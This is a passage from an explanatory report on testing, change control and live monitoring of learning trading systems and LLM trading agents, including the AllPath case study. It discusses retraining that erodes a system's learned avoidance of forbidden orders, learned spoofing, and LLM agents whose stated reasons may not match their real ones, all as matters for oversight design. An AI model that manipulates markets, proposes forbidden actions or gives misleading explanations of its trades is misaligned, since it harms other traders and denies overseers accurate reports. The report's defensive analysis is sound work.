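|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Records of past trading | No | None |
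| Simulated market | Programmed traders | Yes, in the way the developers assumed | None |
| Paper trading | The live market | No | None |
| Small live trial | The live market | Yes, slightly | A little |

### What each test can miss

Historical replay feeds the system recorded prices and orders as if they were arriving live. A firm can cheaply run years of trading in a night, but the recorded market doesn't respond to the system's orders. In the order book from the first example, 600 shares are for sale at €50.01 and 900 at €50.02. If the example system buys the 600 in a real market, the best selling price rises to €50.02. In the replay, the next record still shows 600 shares at €50.01, because nobody bought them on the day of the recording. The system can buy them repeatedly, and could reach its position limit of 5,000 shares in 1.25 seconds without paying more than €50.01.

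Orders that wait in the book cause a subtler error. Suppose the system places a buy order for 200 shares at €49.99, behind 500 already waiting there, and the record then shows a sale of 400 shares at that price. Most exchanges fill orders at the same price in order of arrival, so the system would have bought nothing, but a simple replay ignores the queue and credits it with 200 shares. In a real market, its order would trade mostly when a large seller fills every buy order at €49.99, often just before the price falls further. Market makers earn their income from waiting orders, so a careless replay can make a losing policy look profitable.

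Replaying recorded market data also can't show whether a system would learn to manipulate prices. The traders in a recording don't react to a misleading buy order, so the system never earns the profit that would reinforce spoofing. Replay can give an LLM agent an unfair advantage, because its training text may describe what happened next.

A simulated market reacts to the system's trades, but only in the ways its developers assumed. If the simulated buyers always return within ten seconds of a price fall, the system will learn to wait ten seconds before selling. This will look like a good habit when the firm tests the system in the same simulator, but real buyers may stay away for hours. The firm should therefore test in a simulator that it did not use for training, with simulated traders that behave differently.

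The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms found large differences in how they tested their algorithms. Some firms invented stressful scenarios, some replayed historical periods of stress, and some did both. The better firms quickly added each new market shock to their test data and ran simulations often, whether or not an algorithm had changed. Other firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered few market conditions, and some firms had no written testing procedure. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations.

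The same review found that some firms focused on whether the algorithm worked and relied mainly on surveillance after trading to find misconduct. This is risky when the system keeps learning. If it learns to profit from spoofing, surveillance will catch this only after it has misled real traders, whereas a simulator that reacts to its orders could have revealed the problem before release.

Paper trading connects the system to live prices but simulates the execution of its orders. It tests how the system handles problems that recorded data doesn't contain, such as interrupted data feeds, late messages and unexpected replies from a broker. The prices still don't respond to the system's orders, so the errors in simulating waiting orders remain.

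Shadow testing runs a new version of a system beside the one that is trading, on the same live data, and records its orders without sending them. India's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), proposed in June 2025 that firms do this with AI models before release (*Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*). Developers have to choose which position the shadow version is given. If it is given the real position, the test doesn't show how it handles the results of its own decisions. If it keeps a simulated position instead, the test depends on simulated trades.

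The last stage uses real money. The FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and considered it good practice to make small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many firms gave an established algorithm the same review as a new one when they moved it to another market.

At a twentieth of normal size, the example system would send orders for 10 shares, with a position limit of 250 shares and a daily loss limit of €750. Real traders now respond to its orders, but hardly at all, because its largest position is less than half of the 600 shares offered at the best selling price. A full position of 5,000 shares is more than three times everything for sale in that order book. A short trial is also unlikely to include a bad day. If a three-standard-deviation loss occurs about one day in 740, as estimated earlier, a 20-day trial has a 97% chance of not including one.

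RTS 6 also requires firms to test that the algorithm communicates correctly with the exchange's systems (conformance testing) and to stress test their capacity. ESMA interprets the stress test as handling twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If the example system has peaked at 20 orders a second, its connections and checks have to cope with 40.

A system that learns during its trial changes while the firm is testing it. The firm can switch learning off and test a fixed policy, or leave it on and test the learning as well. With learning on, a single trial shows only one of the ways the system could have changed.

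### How small changes add up

Testing gives the firm evidence only about the version it tested. Suppose the firm retrains the example system every night on the latest data, and each retraining raises the average order size by 2%. The firm's policy requires a full retest when order size changes by more than 5%. Staff compare each new version with the previous night's, see a 2% change, and release it without a full retest.

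| Night | Average order | Change since the night before | Change since the last full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 shares | – | – |
| 1 | 204 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 208 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 212 | 2% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 244 | 2% | 21.9% |
| 20 | 297 | 2% | 48.6% |

After 20 nights the average order is 49% larger than the one the firm tested, even though nobody has broken the policy. A runaway fault would now reach the position limit after 17 orders instead of 25. The average order would not reach the gateway's hard limit of 1,000 shares until the 82nd night.

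The remedy is to compare each new version with the last fully tested one, so that the change passes 5% on the third night and the firm has to retest. This also avoids needless tests, since a setting that goes up 2% one night and down 2% the next stays close to where it started.

This remedy also has a weakness. If the version from the third night passes its test, it becomes the new basis for comparison, and the next retest comes on the sixth night. By the twentieth night the firm has run six full tests, each on a system only 6% different from the last, and the average order has still grown to 297 shares. So the firm also needs to compare each night's version with the one it first approved. With a bound of 25%, this comparison would trigger on the twelfth night, and the people who wrote the mandate would have to decide whether "a small scale" still describes what the system does.

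Comparing only order sizes also misses many changes in behavior. In the earlier Q-learning example, one loss made the system lower its quotes instead of keeping them, but its orders stayed at 200 shares. A better comparison gives both versions the same recorded situations and counts how often they choose different actions. If they differ in 300 of 10,000, staff can review those 300. The set needs plenty of rare situations, such as a full position in a falling market, because otherwise a complete reversal in those situations would barely change the total.

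ESMA warns twice about accumulating recalibrations in its February 2026 briefing, once for algorithms in general and once for AI, but gives no threshold. A material change is any that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Firms must record, timestamp and approve each one, and test the algorithm afterwards.

ESMA lists "retraining or modifying machine learning components" among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider a retest. This is less strict than its own definition suggests. Almost any retraining may alter behaviour, so the definition, read literally, would require a test after every one, and a system that learns from each trade would need a test after every trade. In practice the firm has to decide which retrainings are material and be able to defend its threshold. A threshold based on change since the last tested version is much easier to defend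 than one based on change since the previous day.

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that most of the ten firms reviewed had written down what counts as a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Others had no written definition, and their boards received no information about releases. The regulator obtained attestations from two of the ten firms, in which a senior person formally confirms that the firm is acting on a problem.

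### India's rules on undisclosed logic

India treats some changed algorithms as new ones. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) covers programs that individual investors run through their brokers. Users can see and reproduce the logic of a "white box" program but not that of a "black box" program, whose provider must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. If a black box's logic changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm and write a new report. For both types, brokers must also ask the exchange to approve any change to an approved algorithm. After several delays, these rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, the date set in SEBI (2025).

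SEBI's circular does not explain whether retraining changes an algorithm's "logic". If the learned policy counts as logic, a black box that retrains every night would need some 250 registrations a year, each with a research report, which would be unworkable. If only the code that people wrote counts, the policy could change completely under a single registration. SEBI left the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs re-approval.

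Investors who write their own programs have to register a program only if it sends more than 10 orders a second to an exchange, and a registered program needs re-approval when its logic changes, as Finsec Law's *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* explains. The example system would have to be registered because it sends 20 orders a second, but at 9 orders a second it could change every night without approval.

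India also requires regular testing, even when an algorithm has not changed. Holders of approved algorithm accounts must take part in mock trading sessions, which exchanges run without real transactions. The sessions are monthly, and individuals who run their own programs are exempt, according to the National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). SEBI's *Draft Circular for Trading Software and Technology at Stock Exchanges*, published for comment in June 2026, would apply this requirement to each approved algorithm and its servers instead of to user accounts.

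Scheduled tests are a useful backstop for a system that keeps learning, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change. But at 2% a night, the example system's orders would grow by 52% over the roughly 21 trading nights between monthly tests.

### Freeze, approve or bound

A firm can choose among three policies for a system that could keep learning. The simplest is to freeze the model after testing, so that the firm trades only with the version that passed. The drawback is that a frozen model does not adapt when the market changes. With a frozen forecast, the fund in the earlier example would still buy 7,200 shares in the first hour, when a forecast using the latest data would lead it to buy 8,160. For an LLM agent, the firm has to freeze the memory, the instructions and the exact version of the underlying model, because a change to any of them can alter the agent's trades.

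The second policy is to retrain at intervals and approve each new version. The more often a firm retrains, the more often it is likely to release a faulty version. Suppose one retrained version in 50 has a serious fault, and the tests catch nine in ten of these faults. With the same model and tests, a firm will release a faulty version about once in 42 years if it retrains monthly, but about once every two years if it retrains on all 250 trading nights. Nightly approval also means that people must review 250 mostly harmless changes a year, which encourages them to approve changes without checking them properly.

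The third policy is to let the system change without approval within a range that the firm has tested. If the system may vary only its order size, between 150 and 250 shares, and its distance from the midpoint, between one and three cents, the firm can test the four combinations of extreme values and a sample of those in between. Ten adjustable settings have 1,024 combinations of extreme values, and a neural network has thousands of settings or more, none of which means anything by itself. The firm therefore has to limit the network's actions instead of its settings, and the tests have to show that the system is acceptable anywhere within those limits. In the nightly example, an upper limit of 250 shares would keep the average order at 250 from the twelfth night on.

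For a system like the example market maker, it seems best to let a copy of the learner update after every trade while the version that sends orders stays fixed. At intervals, staff compare the copy with the last tested version and decide whether the copy should replace it. The system adapts more slowly this way, but the firm always knows which version is trading. Letting the live policy learn is hardest to reconcile with ESMA's definition, though it may suit a few settings with narrow bounds.

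### Safeguards that retraining removes

Retraining can remove good behaviour as well as add bad behaviour. Suppose developers train the example system in a simulator with a large penalty for exceeding its position limit, and its neural network learns a value of −50 for buying more shares at the limit of 5,000. The firm then retrains the network every night on live trades. The gateway blocks every breach, so the live data contain no penalties, but they contain many profitable purchases at positions of 4,000 or 4,500 shares. Each of these raises the network's estimates for similar states, including the state at the limit. If the value there rises by 5 a night, it will be above zero after eleven nights, and the policy may start proposing purchases that it had learned to avoid.

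The gateway still rejects those orders, so the firm's loss and position reports look normal. The firm finds out about the problem when the gateway fails, or when the firm moves the policy to a system with weaker checks.

Ordinary tests may not reveal that retraining has weakened a system's learned avoidance of forbidden actions, because they measure how well it trades with its safeguards in place. A firm can test for this by running each retrained version in a simulator with the gateway and safety layer switched off and counting the forbidden actions it proposes. Each version should face the same situations, including some that live trading never reaches. Mixing some of the original penalized examples into each night's training data would also help the system keep avoiding those actions.

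The same caution applies to LLM agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused all 240 requests for spoofing strategies in the experiments described earlier. A firm that then trained such a model on its own trading profits could not assume that the model would still refuse, and would have to repeat the test.

### An agent that revised its own strategies

*AllPath* (Tian Zhang, 2026) describes a trial of two of the three policies on one system, which makes the three easier to judge. The system, also called AllPath, is an LLM agent that Zhang runs alone on a broker's paper-trading account, with live prices and no real money. Ordinary code checks the agent's trading rules against the market every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night a language model, Claude Opus 5 in the period studied, reviews the day and may propose changes to its own strategies. During this review it can read data and write notes, but it can't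 place orders or approve anything.

Each strategy is a file with four parts: a thesis that explains the position, the rules for buying and selling, an authorization level that sets who may act on the rules, and a status that shows whether the code is monitoring them. A proposal may change the thesis and the rules, but the agent cannot change the authorization level or the status. It can therefore tighten a stop-loss, but it cannot authorize itself to trade without approval or stop the code from monitoring the rules.

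Code applies a revision only if it changes nothing but the thesis and rules, has a higher version number, and started from a file byte-for-byte identical to the current one. The last check catches approvals that have gone out of date. Suppose two proposals start from a file with a stop-loss at $140. One raises the stop to $150, and the other adds a buying rule and leaves the stop at $140. Without this check, if the operator approved the first and then the second, the second would overwrite the file and put the stop back to $140. With it, the second proposal goes back to the queue. A reviewer whom Zhang used to attack the code found a fault of this kind before release.

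In August, the operator had to approve each proposal from the nightly review until the evening of the 27th. From then on, proposals that passed the code checks took effect automatically.

| | Human approval | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Proposals from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Refused by the operator | 2 | – |
| Rejected by the code checks | 0 | 0 |
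| Time from proposal to decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes at most |

Approval took from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, and the longest wait ran over a weekend. An overnight delay does little harm to strategies that run for weeks, but approval that slow would be useless for a system that must adapt during the day.

In both cases, prices had risen, so the agent's rules for buying after a fall could no longer trigger, and it proposed to buy near the current price. The proposals were well argued and passed every code check, but Zhang refused them, believing that semiconductor shares move in cycles and that it was better to wait for the price to come back. The paper doesn't establish who was right about the market, but it shows that Zhang's refusals rested on a view that no check of the file's format could include.

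The agent's first change to its own strategy corrected a mistake in its limits. The strategy for Nvidia shares expressed position sizes as decimals, so 0.2 meant 20% of the portfolio. But the caps on further purchases were in percent, and allowed buying only while the position was "less than 12". Even a position of 100% counted as 1, so the caps could never stop a purchase. The agent found the error in its nightly review, and Zhang approved the correction, which changed the caps to 0.16 and 0.2. A rule that every weight must lie between 0 and 1 would have rejected the original file. The episode also counts in favour of letting an agent review its own rules, since the person in charge had not seen the error.

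The 56 revisions made during the automatic period changed 20 strategies. Every revision rewrote a thesis, 49 edited existing rules, and 16 added new rules, 19 in total. The agent moved four stop-loss prices closer to the market and five further away, so it was not steadily loosening its own limits. Zhang could still change strategies by chatting with the agent, where every change needed approval, and removed 11 of the 19 added rules this way, a median of eight days after they were added. For example, the agent added a rule for selling options to four strategies on 31 August, and Zhang removed it from all four on 8 September.

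Human review therefore continued, but about a week after the change instead of a few hours before it. On a real-money account, some of those rules could have traded in the meantime. Zhang notes that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong, since an operator may be reorganising the strategy for other reasons.

The code checks rejected nothing, but this is weak evidence that the revisions were good. The checks test whether a file is consistent, not whether its trading rules are sensible, and a proposal had to pass most of the same tests before it could enter the queue. A second safeguard would have restored human approval if the account had fallen too far from its peak. It never triggered, so the study cannot show whether it would have restored approval in time.

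The worst failures were unrelated to the revisions. All four live strategies were marked as drafts for days, so the code did not monitor them and their stop-losses were inactive, but every screen displayed them as normal. Zhang found this by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label. The agent could not have fixed the error itself, because a rule prevents it from changing a strategy's status. On another occasion, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, so AllPath recorded orders that did not exist and used up five rules that could each fire only once. Zhang noticed this while reading the journal.

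No backtest would have revealed either problem, because both arose between the trading logic and the systems around it. Of the 20 faults that Zhang lists, six appeared only in live operation and 13 were found beforehand, when the reviewer tried to break the code. The remaining entry is the ban on changing authorization and status. These findings support both a period of paper trading and trying to attack the system before release, which the usual sequence of tests does not include.

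The study is weak evidence about approval policies. It covers seven and a half weeks, one person and one set of shares, and the person whose judgement it examines wrote the paper. The two periods came one after the other in a changing market. Zhang claims only that these events happened, not that either arrangement was safer. A person with savings at stake might have checked more carefully or interfered more.

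### Who may change the model

AllPath's files recorded every change and who proposed it. Two Sigma, a large New York investment manager, shows the risk of letting people change a model without approval. In January 2025 the firm settled charges that it had failed to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its investment models and had failed in supervision and compliance (SEC (2025)). It agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, in a settlement that also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules, and had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

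The SEC charged Jian Wu, a model developer at Two Sigma, with fraud in September 2025, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had presented the models as sources of new forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. According to the SEC's complaint, this led the firm to trade securities in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost clients at least $165 million, while Wu received millions of dollars in extra pay.

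Testing each model's accuracy might not have exposed the problem, because a model that copies a good forecast is also accurate. The damage came from combining the models, because the firm counted one forecast several times as if each were independent. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to compare the models with one another or with the versions the firm had approved.

For a frozen model, a firm can easily automate the check that the running version is the approved one. The firm computes a digital fingerprint of the approved code and settings, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The trading system then blocks any version whose fingerprint doesn't match. Changing the model's settings should also require a second person's consent, and no developer should be able to approve a change that affects their own pay.

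When a system keeps learning, a changed fingerprint is not evidence of an unauthorized edit by a developer, because nightly training also changes the settings. The firm can instead save the data, starting version and random seed of each training run, and rerun a sample of the runs on a separate machine. If a rerun's settings differ from those in use by more than the small rounding differences between computers, something other than the recorded training has changed the model.

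## Monitoring the system while it trades

Rerunning a night's training shows whether the recorded data produced the system's current settings, but not whether those settings still work in today's market. The firm therefore also has to watch the system while it trades, mainly for drift, which happens when the system's behaviour or the market gradually moves away from what the firm tested.

### What to watch

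Profit is slow to show that a system has stopped working. Suppose the example system earns €1,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of €2,500. If it stopped making money, chance could explain the first few poor days. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so after 25 trading days it is €2,500/√25 = €500. It therefore takes five weeks for the €1,000 shortfall to reach twice the uncertainty, a common minimum for ruling out chance.

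Other readings react sooner:

| What to watch | Readings for the example system | A problem they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age of the latest price, size of price moves, time spent in each state | A frozen data feed, or a market unlike the one in the tests |
| Actions | Order size, share of orders cancelled, position | A policy that has changed |
| Results | Profit per trade, price a minute after each trade | Better-informed traders who profit at the system's expense |
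| Limits | How often the gateway rejects an order or the safety layer changes one | A policy that proposes forbidden actions |

The price a minute after each trade is more useful to monitor than daily profit because it gives a reading for every trade rather than one a day. If the system buys at €49.99 and the midpoint a minute later is usually €49.97, it is mostly buying from people who know the price is about to fall.

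The counts in the last row matter most for a system that keeps learning. In the earlier example, nightly retraining gradually removed the system's learned avoidance of its position limit, but its loss and position reports stayed normal because the gateway rejected the excess orders. A rise from two rejected orders a day to 200 would reveal the problem the same day. A firm that already collects these counts to judge its limits can also use them to detect changes in the orders the policy attempts.

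Most methods of detecting drift track a model's errors, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that this is impractical when the correct answer takes a long time to arrive. A fund that holds shares for a year has this problem, so it has to watch the system's inputs and actions instead. It then assumes that a change in either means worse performance, but a system can also trade differently because it has adapted well.

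### Comparing today with the test period

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a set of readings has moved from an earlier set. Banks use it to check credit models. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks may have to wait a year to learn which borrowers default. But they can see at once whether new applicants resemble the people in the model's original data.

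To calculate the index, staff sort the readings into groups. For each group, q is its share of the readings in the reference period and p is its share now:

PSI = sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the firm records the size of the example system's position every minute, counting long and short positions alike:

| Position (shares) | When tested (q) | Today (p) | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
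|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 50% | 40% | 0.0223 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 30% | 25% | 0.0091 |
| 2,001–3,500 | 15% | 20% | 0.0144 |
| 3,501–5,000 | 5% | 15% | 0.1099 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1557 |

No term can be negative, so an increase in one group can't cancel a decrease in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.156 is worth investigating. Most of the total comes from the last group, because the system spent three times as long near its position limit as in the tests, although it never exceeded the limit. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of breakdown by group because it shows where the drift occurred.

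Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. One reason is that chance alone produces a PSI above zero. If nothing has changed and the readings are independent, the index averages roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of readings. With four groups and 510 readings, that is 3/510, or 0.006. With 30 readings it is 0.1, which reaches the rule of thumb. The last group would also be empty about one time in five, and the formula would then contain the logarithm of zero. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) counted false alarms over 30 days and found that PSI raised one on nearly every day when it had fewer than about 200 readings.

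Positions measured a minute apart are not independent either. If the example system typically keeps a similar position for half an hour, its 510 readings carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Chance would then produce an average PSI of about 0.18, so today's 0.156 would be unremarkable. The firm could pool several weeks of readings, or measure how much the index varies between ordinary days and compare today's value with that.

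The reference readings are also a sample, so they vary randomly too. In the simulations reported in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, scaling the index incorrectly raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 32% when the two samples were the same size.

### Adding up small deviations

PSI ignores the order in which readings arrive. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations as they occur, so a small change that persists eventually raises an alarm. The method dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on quality control. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, give the usual formula for detecting an increase:

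Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ₀ − K), with an alarm when Uₜ exceeds H

X is the latest reading, μ₀ is its normal average, and U starts at zero. K is half the smallest shift that the firm wants to detect quickly. H is the alarm threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but slows detection. A second sum with the signs reversed detects decreases.

Suppose the example system's average order in each minute is normally 200 shares, with a standard deviation of 10. The firm wants to detect a rise of 10 shares, so K is 5, and it sets H at 50. Each minute adds the reading minus 205 to the sum:

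| Minute | Average order (shares) | Reading − 205 | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 212 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 208 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 218 | 13 | 23 |
| 5 | 206 | 1 | 24 |
| 6 | 215 | 10 | 34 |
| 7 | 211 | 6 | 40 |
| 8 | 219 | 14 | 54 (alarm) |

None of these readings is unusual by itself. The highest, 219, is less than two standard deviations above normal. But seven readings in a row above 205 are very unlikely if the average is still 200.

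The choice of the baseline, μ₀, is critical for a system that keeps adapting. Franck and colleagues report that quality engineers fix it in advance, as a target or from initial data, whereas researchers on drift in machine learning mostly use the average of all readings so far. A running average drifts with the system. If the average order grows by 2% a night, as in the earlier retraining example, the baseline grows too and hides part of the change. The baseline should therefore come from the last fully tested version, for the same reason that retests should start from that version.

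CUSUM and PSI detect different changes. If the system began sending half its orders for 100 shares and half for 300, the average would still be 200 and the CUSUM would stay near zero, but the PSI of order sizes would jump. However, PSI needs many readings to be reliable, while the CUSUM above raised an alarm within eight minutes.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

The simplest alarm sounds when a single reading is too far from normal. If readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them are more than three standard deviations from the average even when nothing is wrong. Checking a measure every minute of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day gives 510 readings, and so about 1.4 false alarms. A firm watching 20 measures on one system gets about 28 false alarms a day, and investigating them for ten minutes each takes more than half the working day of the person in charge.

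With the alarm set at four standard deviations, all 20 measures together produce less than one false alarm a day, but real changes take longer to detect. If a measure's average rises by two standard deviations, an alarm set at three sounds when a reading is at least one standard deviation above the new average. This happens 16% of the time, so the alarm takes about 6 minutes to sound on average. An alarm set at four has a 2.3% chance of sounding each minute and takes 44 minutes on average, during which the example system could send up to 52,800 orders.

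A CUSUM makes this choice less painful because it uses earlier readings as well as the latest one. JMP, which makes statistics software, publishes average waiting times for a CUSUM with K at half a standard deviation and H at five, the settings in the order-size example. The table below converts them into a day's monitoring of 20 measures. The last row is an estimate from a standard approximation, with H raised until the CUSUM gives as few false alarms as the four-standard-deviation alarm:

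| Alarm | False alarms a day, 20 measures | Minutes to notice a shift of one standard deviation | Minutes to notice a shift of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 standard deviations | 28 | 44 | 6 |
| One reading beyond 4 standard deviations | 0.65 | 740 | 44 |
| CUSUM, H = 5 standard deviations | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| CUSUM, H = 8.5 standard deviations | 0.65 | 17 | 6 |

With the same number of false alarms, the CUSUM detects a shift of two standard deviations in about 6 minutes, while the single-reading alarm takes 44. For a shift of one standard deviation, the single-reading alarm would take more than a trading day on average. But it is better for sudden, large changes, so a firm would benefit from using both. In JMP's figures, the single-reading alarm is better for shifts of more than about two and a half standard deviations.

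### How real readings differ

Real market data are neither normally distributed nor independent. Nandi and colleagues compared their simulator, TradeGauntlet, with a day of Nasdaq records for five stocks. The real 60-second returns were two to four times as volatile as the simulated ones. They also had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and their volatile periods clustered together.

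Extreme values can greatly increase the number of false alarms. Suppose the 20 measures follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model for returns with frequent extremes. An alarm set at four standard deviations then produces about 49 false alarms a day instead of 0.65. To get back to 0.65, the firm would have to raise the threshold to about 12 standard deviations, and it would then hardly ever detect a shift of two standard deviations.

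Because of clustering, a firm might have no alarms for two quiet weeks and then 40 in one afternoon, just when its staff are busiest. A price jump can also change the system's order size, cancellations and position within a minute, so several measures respond to the same event. A CUSUM is particularly unreliable when readings depend on earlier ones. If a position happens to stay high for half an hour, it adds to the sum every minute, although nothing has drifted. The waiting times in the table are therefore only a rough guide.

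A better way is to set thresholds from the system's own history. The firm runs its monitor on several months of the tested version's ordinary trading and raises each threshold until the number of false alarms is acceptable. It should compare each reading with readings from the same time on other days, because trading at the opening differs from trading at noon.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for models that predict patients' medical risks, shows why the history has to come from the system being monitored. It applied one CUSUM threshold to three simulated groups of patients. All 27 false alarms came from one group, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The study therefore recommends no default threshold and advises fixing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, calibrating on data from the population that the model serves, and recalibrating when that population changes.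 A higher threshold produced no false alarms in one group, but the study warns that this may be a poor choice because a worsening model stays in use until the monitor detects the problem.

A firm that watches many measures needs a stricter threshold on each to limit false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of measures, which for 20 measures raises the threshold from three standard deviations to about 3.8. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* found that this correction consistently reduced false alarms but made the detectors less sensitive. Watching fewer measures also reduces false alarms without making the detectors less sensitive, provided that the firm keeps the measures that would reveal a serious fault.

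### Who has to watch

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading, including across markets and products, whenever they are sending orders to an exchange. They must also monitor trading by clients who use the firm's trading code. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this monitoring, and so must either the risk management function or a separate risk control function. The risk control function may be an outside company, but it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions.

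ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. An IT department doesn't qualify either, because it lacks the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm has to test its emergency contacts, including those for outside trading hours.

The monitoring system must alert staff within five seconds of an event. In the runaway fault described earlier, the position limit would have stopped the buying before the alert arrived. The rule is harder to apply to drift, which is gradual and has no single moment from which to count. If the five seconds start when a measure crosses its threshold, a firm could take 44 minutes to detect a shift and still comply.

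Article 16 also requires alerts to help staff identify "unanticipated trading activities". Staff can recognise these only if the firm has written down what it expects the system to do. The FCA found that many of the ten firms in its 2025 review kept a detailed inventory that described each algorithm's intended behaviour. For a learning system, measurements from the last tested version can provide much of that description.

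### An alarm about a model that cannot explain itself

Suppose an alarm shows that the example system's average order has risen from 200 shares to 240. The risk officer calls the trader, who can't explain why the neural network is placing larger orders. The AFM holds firms responsible for such a model's behaviour however complex it is, so the firm can't simply attribute the change to the model.

When a system's average order rises from 200 shares to 240, staff can trace the cause. They first compare the data feed with another source, in case the system is reading bad prices. They then run today's inputs through the last fully tested version to see what orders it would have sent. If that version would also have averaged 240 shares, the market has changed and the old policy is responding to it. If it would have averaged 200, the learning is responsible. If it would have averaged 230, the market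 accounts for 30 of the extra 40 shares and the learning for 10. The comparison is approximate, because the tested version would have built up different positions during the day.

Knowing whether larger orders come from learning or from a change in the market doesn't show whether they are a good idea, but it is enough to choose a response. Going back to the tested version undoes a change that came from learning, but it doesn't help if the market has changed. In that case, the options are to lower the system's limits or stop it.

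When nobody can explain an alarm, whoever wants to keep trading tends to win the argument, because the trader can always say that the market is unusual today and the risk officer can rarely disprove it. The firm could shift the burden of proof by agreeing beforehand to tighten the system's limits unless somebody finds a harmless cause within a set time. An independent reviewer is also of little use without understanding the algorithm. At some firms in the FCA's review, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it effectively.

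An LLM agent's stated reason for an order may not be the real one. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that such explanations can make people trust a system too much. Staff should check the agent's explanation against the log. If the agent attributes a purchase to an earnings report, the log should show that the agent read the report before placing the order.

### Watching for misconduct

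Firms have a separate duty to monitor for market manipulation. Article 13 of RTS 6, in the UK's version of the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2020), requires an automated surveillance system that covers every order the firm submits. The system must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if the process is partly manual, and must be able to replay past orders in detail. Staff report suspicious trading to the compliance function, which decides whether to inform the exchange or the regulator.

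The firm can keep each day's trades out of the training data until surveillance has cleared them, so that the system doesn't learn a harmful habit before the alert arrives. This works with the earlier arrangement, in which a copy of the learner updates while a fixed version trades, but the copy would then learn a day behind the market.

In the TradeGauntlet sessions described earlier, in which two Claude models traded, every conduct alert came from an agent trading with itself. Order checks reduced the alerts to zero by rejecting any order that would trade with the agent's own waiting order, so the lack of alerts is little evidence of how the agents behaved. Similarly, an alarm for positions above 6,000 shares will never go off if the gateway caps positions at 5,000, whatever the policy has learned. Rejected orders are better evidence of what an agent is trying to do.

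The checks also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. The one-sentence reminder about conduct helped Sonnet but not Haiku, so a firm that replaces one model with another can't assume the same instruction will still help.

Nandi and colleagues also measured how often three detectors flagged honest trading. Besides their fixed conduct rules, they tried a limit on the ratio of orders to trades, and a statistical model that learned from examples to tell honest sessions from manipulative ones. They ran them on simple programs with legitimate tasks, including a large market maker that often replaced its quotes:

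| Detector | False alerts in 100 sessions of the large market maker | False alerts in 400 sessions of other honest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conduct rules | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of orders to trades | 22 | 1 |
| Learned detector | 15 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 23 | 1 |

The fixed rules look best here, but the study also found that such rules can miss harmful patterns of trading. The researchers had set the learned detector to flag at most 5% of the honest sessions used in training. In new sessions, it falsely flagged only the large market maker, the program most like the example system. Each session lasted 12 minutes, so at the rate seen in the new sessions, a market maker would set off about six false alerts in a trading day.

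Real manipulation is probably rare, which makes such alerts hard to use. Suppose one session in 1,000 is manipulative and the detector always catches it. It also flags about 150 of the 999 honest sessions, so only about one alert in 150 is real. After a hundred false alerts, a reviewer may close the real one without reading it properly. The FCA found that at some firms a few staff handled a significant volume of alerts, and that investigations often took longer where firms had no formal procedure.

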